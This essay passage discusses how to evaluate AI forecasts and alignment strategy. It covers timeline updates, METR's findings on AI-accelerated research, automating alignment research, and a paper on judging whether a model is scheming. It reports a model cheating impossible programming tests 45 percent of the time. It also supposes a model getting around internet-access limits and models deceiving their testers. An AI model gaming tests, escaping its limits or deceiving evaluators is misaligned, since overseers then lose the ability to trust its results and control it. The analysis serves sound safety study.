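The grade depended partly on the graders' choices. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by subject, gave a grade of 75 percent. Growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 66 percent of the pace on the group's published graph but 104 percent of the pace in its underlying model, because the graph contained an error.

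The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

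In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast and was five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

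A novice who trusted the group less in February because it had predicted too much too soon would have had to reconsider in November. The new figure supports the original scenario and counts against the group's later model, but it is uncertain: METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group deserves credit for publishing forecasts that could fail and explaining how they failed, which few of the astrologers or bite-mark analysts did.

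Checking the group's predictions doesn't test its advice. *AI 2027* follows roughly the same events to two endings, one in which developers race and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Even if every prediction about 2025 had come true, that would not have shown that slowing down leads to the hopeful ending.

Some forecasts bear more directly on the strategic argument. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade in importance. If such models stay competitive, a plan that relies on keeping the best AI in American hands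 looks weaker, so this failure is also evidence about the strategy.

### Research that people can only argue about

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts this research by how people can evaluate the results. They can evaluate some results by checking whether a number improved, such as how often a model lies in a test. In what he calls normal science, they can check ideas against experiments or proofs. The rest is conceptual research, including philosophy, futurism and overall strategies for AI, which people have to judge by argument because no such check is available in time. The classification does not depend on how much thought a result took. Einstein needed new concepts for relativity, but physicists could check his mathematics and test his predictions.

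Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the research that experiments can evaluate, then use that research to find better ways of judging work that experiments can't evaluate. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help readers find them. They could also simulate a small civilization, have people or models forecast its future, and then continue the simulation to see which forecasts were right.

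The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. He had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both figures. Wentworth thought they differed because one experiment had not measured what the experimenters believed. Carlsmith replied that scientists can usually test such an explanation once somebody suggests it. Wentworth answered that he can usually confirm an AI system's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but he can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing.

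Researchers could test reviewers of AI strategy by removing a known objection from a finished argument and seeing whether the reviewers notice the gap. The test would cover only omissions that someone had already recognized. This is a serious limitation in strategy, where the most important consideration may be one that nobody has raised.

Wei Dai objected that people who make AI more capable can ultimately measure their success by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, and can try again after a failure, whereas people working on safety have to rely on human judgment that may be faulty, and one failure may be final. Dai concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating safety research, and that only laws or social pressure could then slow it. Carlsmith largely agreed. His plan therefore needs time, and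 whether governments and companies would provide it is another question for strategists.

### Safety assessments that look better than they are

A company might use one generation of AI models to research whether the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could go badly wrong even if no model tries to sabotage the work. The company needs an overall assessment of how likely the new model is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Producing one involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

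One such task is deciding what the tests mean. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do great harm and watch what happens, so they test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how closely that relates to the danger. Another task is combining results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models work.

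A shared assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from repeated tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is as likely to be scheming as not, that a safe model always passes a test, and that a scheming one passes half the time. If ten tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9 percent, and a hundred more tests based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

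AI systems that do research could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and may produce more papers than anyone can read carefully or arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already misbehave on hard tasks. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. The cheating was easy to detect because an impossible task has no honest solution, but few safety questions allow such a simple check.

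In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

Carlsmith's essay, written a year earlier, contains a partial reply. The same difficulties affect other research that companies want to automate. This gives companies a commercial reason to overcome them, though he warns that they may do so too late. Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments that don't put anyone at risk. Non-specialists could judge work with a model's help and specialists could then mark the same work, or one team could hide errors in a set of papers for another team to find. Their argument weakens evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it isn't. A company needs to combine many uncertain results to conclude that a model is safe, but one clear case of scheming would be enough to conclude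 that it isn't.

### Incidents, pauses and who learns from them

The incidents and pauses at AI companies in 2026 provide feedback on particular safeguards, which may not be the feedback that AI strategy lacks. Suppose a model gets around the limits on its internet access, staff notice within hours, and the company stops training for two weeks. Its engineers learn quickly and clearly that a particular barrier failed, and anyone who had called it unbreakable was wrong.

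The incident is less useful for deciding between Nora and Victor. He will point out that the model got through, and she will point out that the staff caught it. It would favor one of them only if they had predicted how many incidents there would be, how serious they would be and how soon somebody would notice. The pause shows that the company will stop for two weeks, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. Nobody will see what the training would have produced without a pause.

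Outsiders also receive much less of this feedback than insiders do. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

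In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A threshold provides useful feedback only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and experts with access to private data were still unsure months later.

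People who read METR's public findings drew different conclusions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, while many others remained sceptical. If both sides had published what they expected METR to find beforehand, a novice could have learned something about each of them.

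### Which claims a novice can check now

Strategic advice usually combines several claims, and a novice can test some of them without waiting for the end.

| Claim | What could test it now |
|---|---|
| AI will do most of a company's programming by a certain date | Waiting for the date, if the company publishes the figures |
| A method helps non-specialists find mistakes in AI research | Planting mistakes and counting how many they find |
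| Companies will stop training when a model crosses a danger threshold | Watching what they do, if outsiders can see the measurements |
| Safety methods that work on one generation of models will work on the next | Comparing past generations, though not the one that matters most |
| A pause would make a catastrophe less likely | Checking parts of the argument, such as whether rivals would also pause |
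| Faster medical progress is worth a 1 percent risk of extinction | Nothing, because the answer depends on what people value |

The persuasion tournament suggests that a good record on the first claim is weak evidence about the fifth. A novice does better to identify the testable claims that a strategist's advice depends on and track how they turn out. If she recommends a pause because she expects rivals to join it, and they refuse, the novice has a reason to doubt this advice even if her forecasts about programming were excellent.

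Companies could also make the fourth claim easier to test by increasing their models' abilities in smaller steps. If a safety method becomes gradually less reliable, ten small steps give people several chances to notice before it fails completely, while one large step may give them none. But if Victor is right, the method will seem to work at every step until a model is capable enough to deceive the people testing it.
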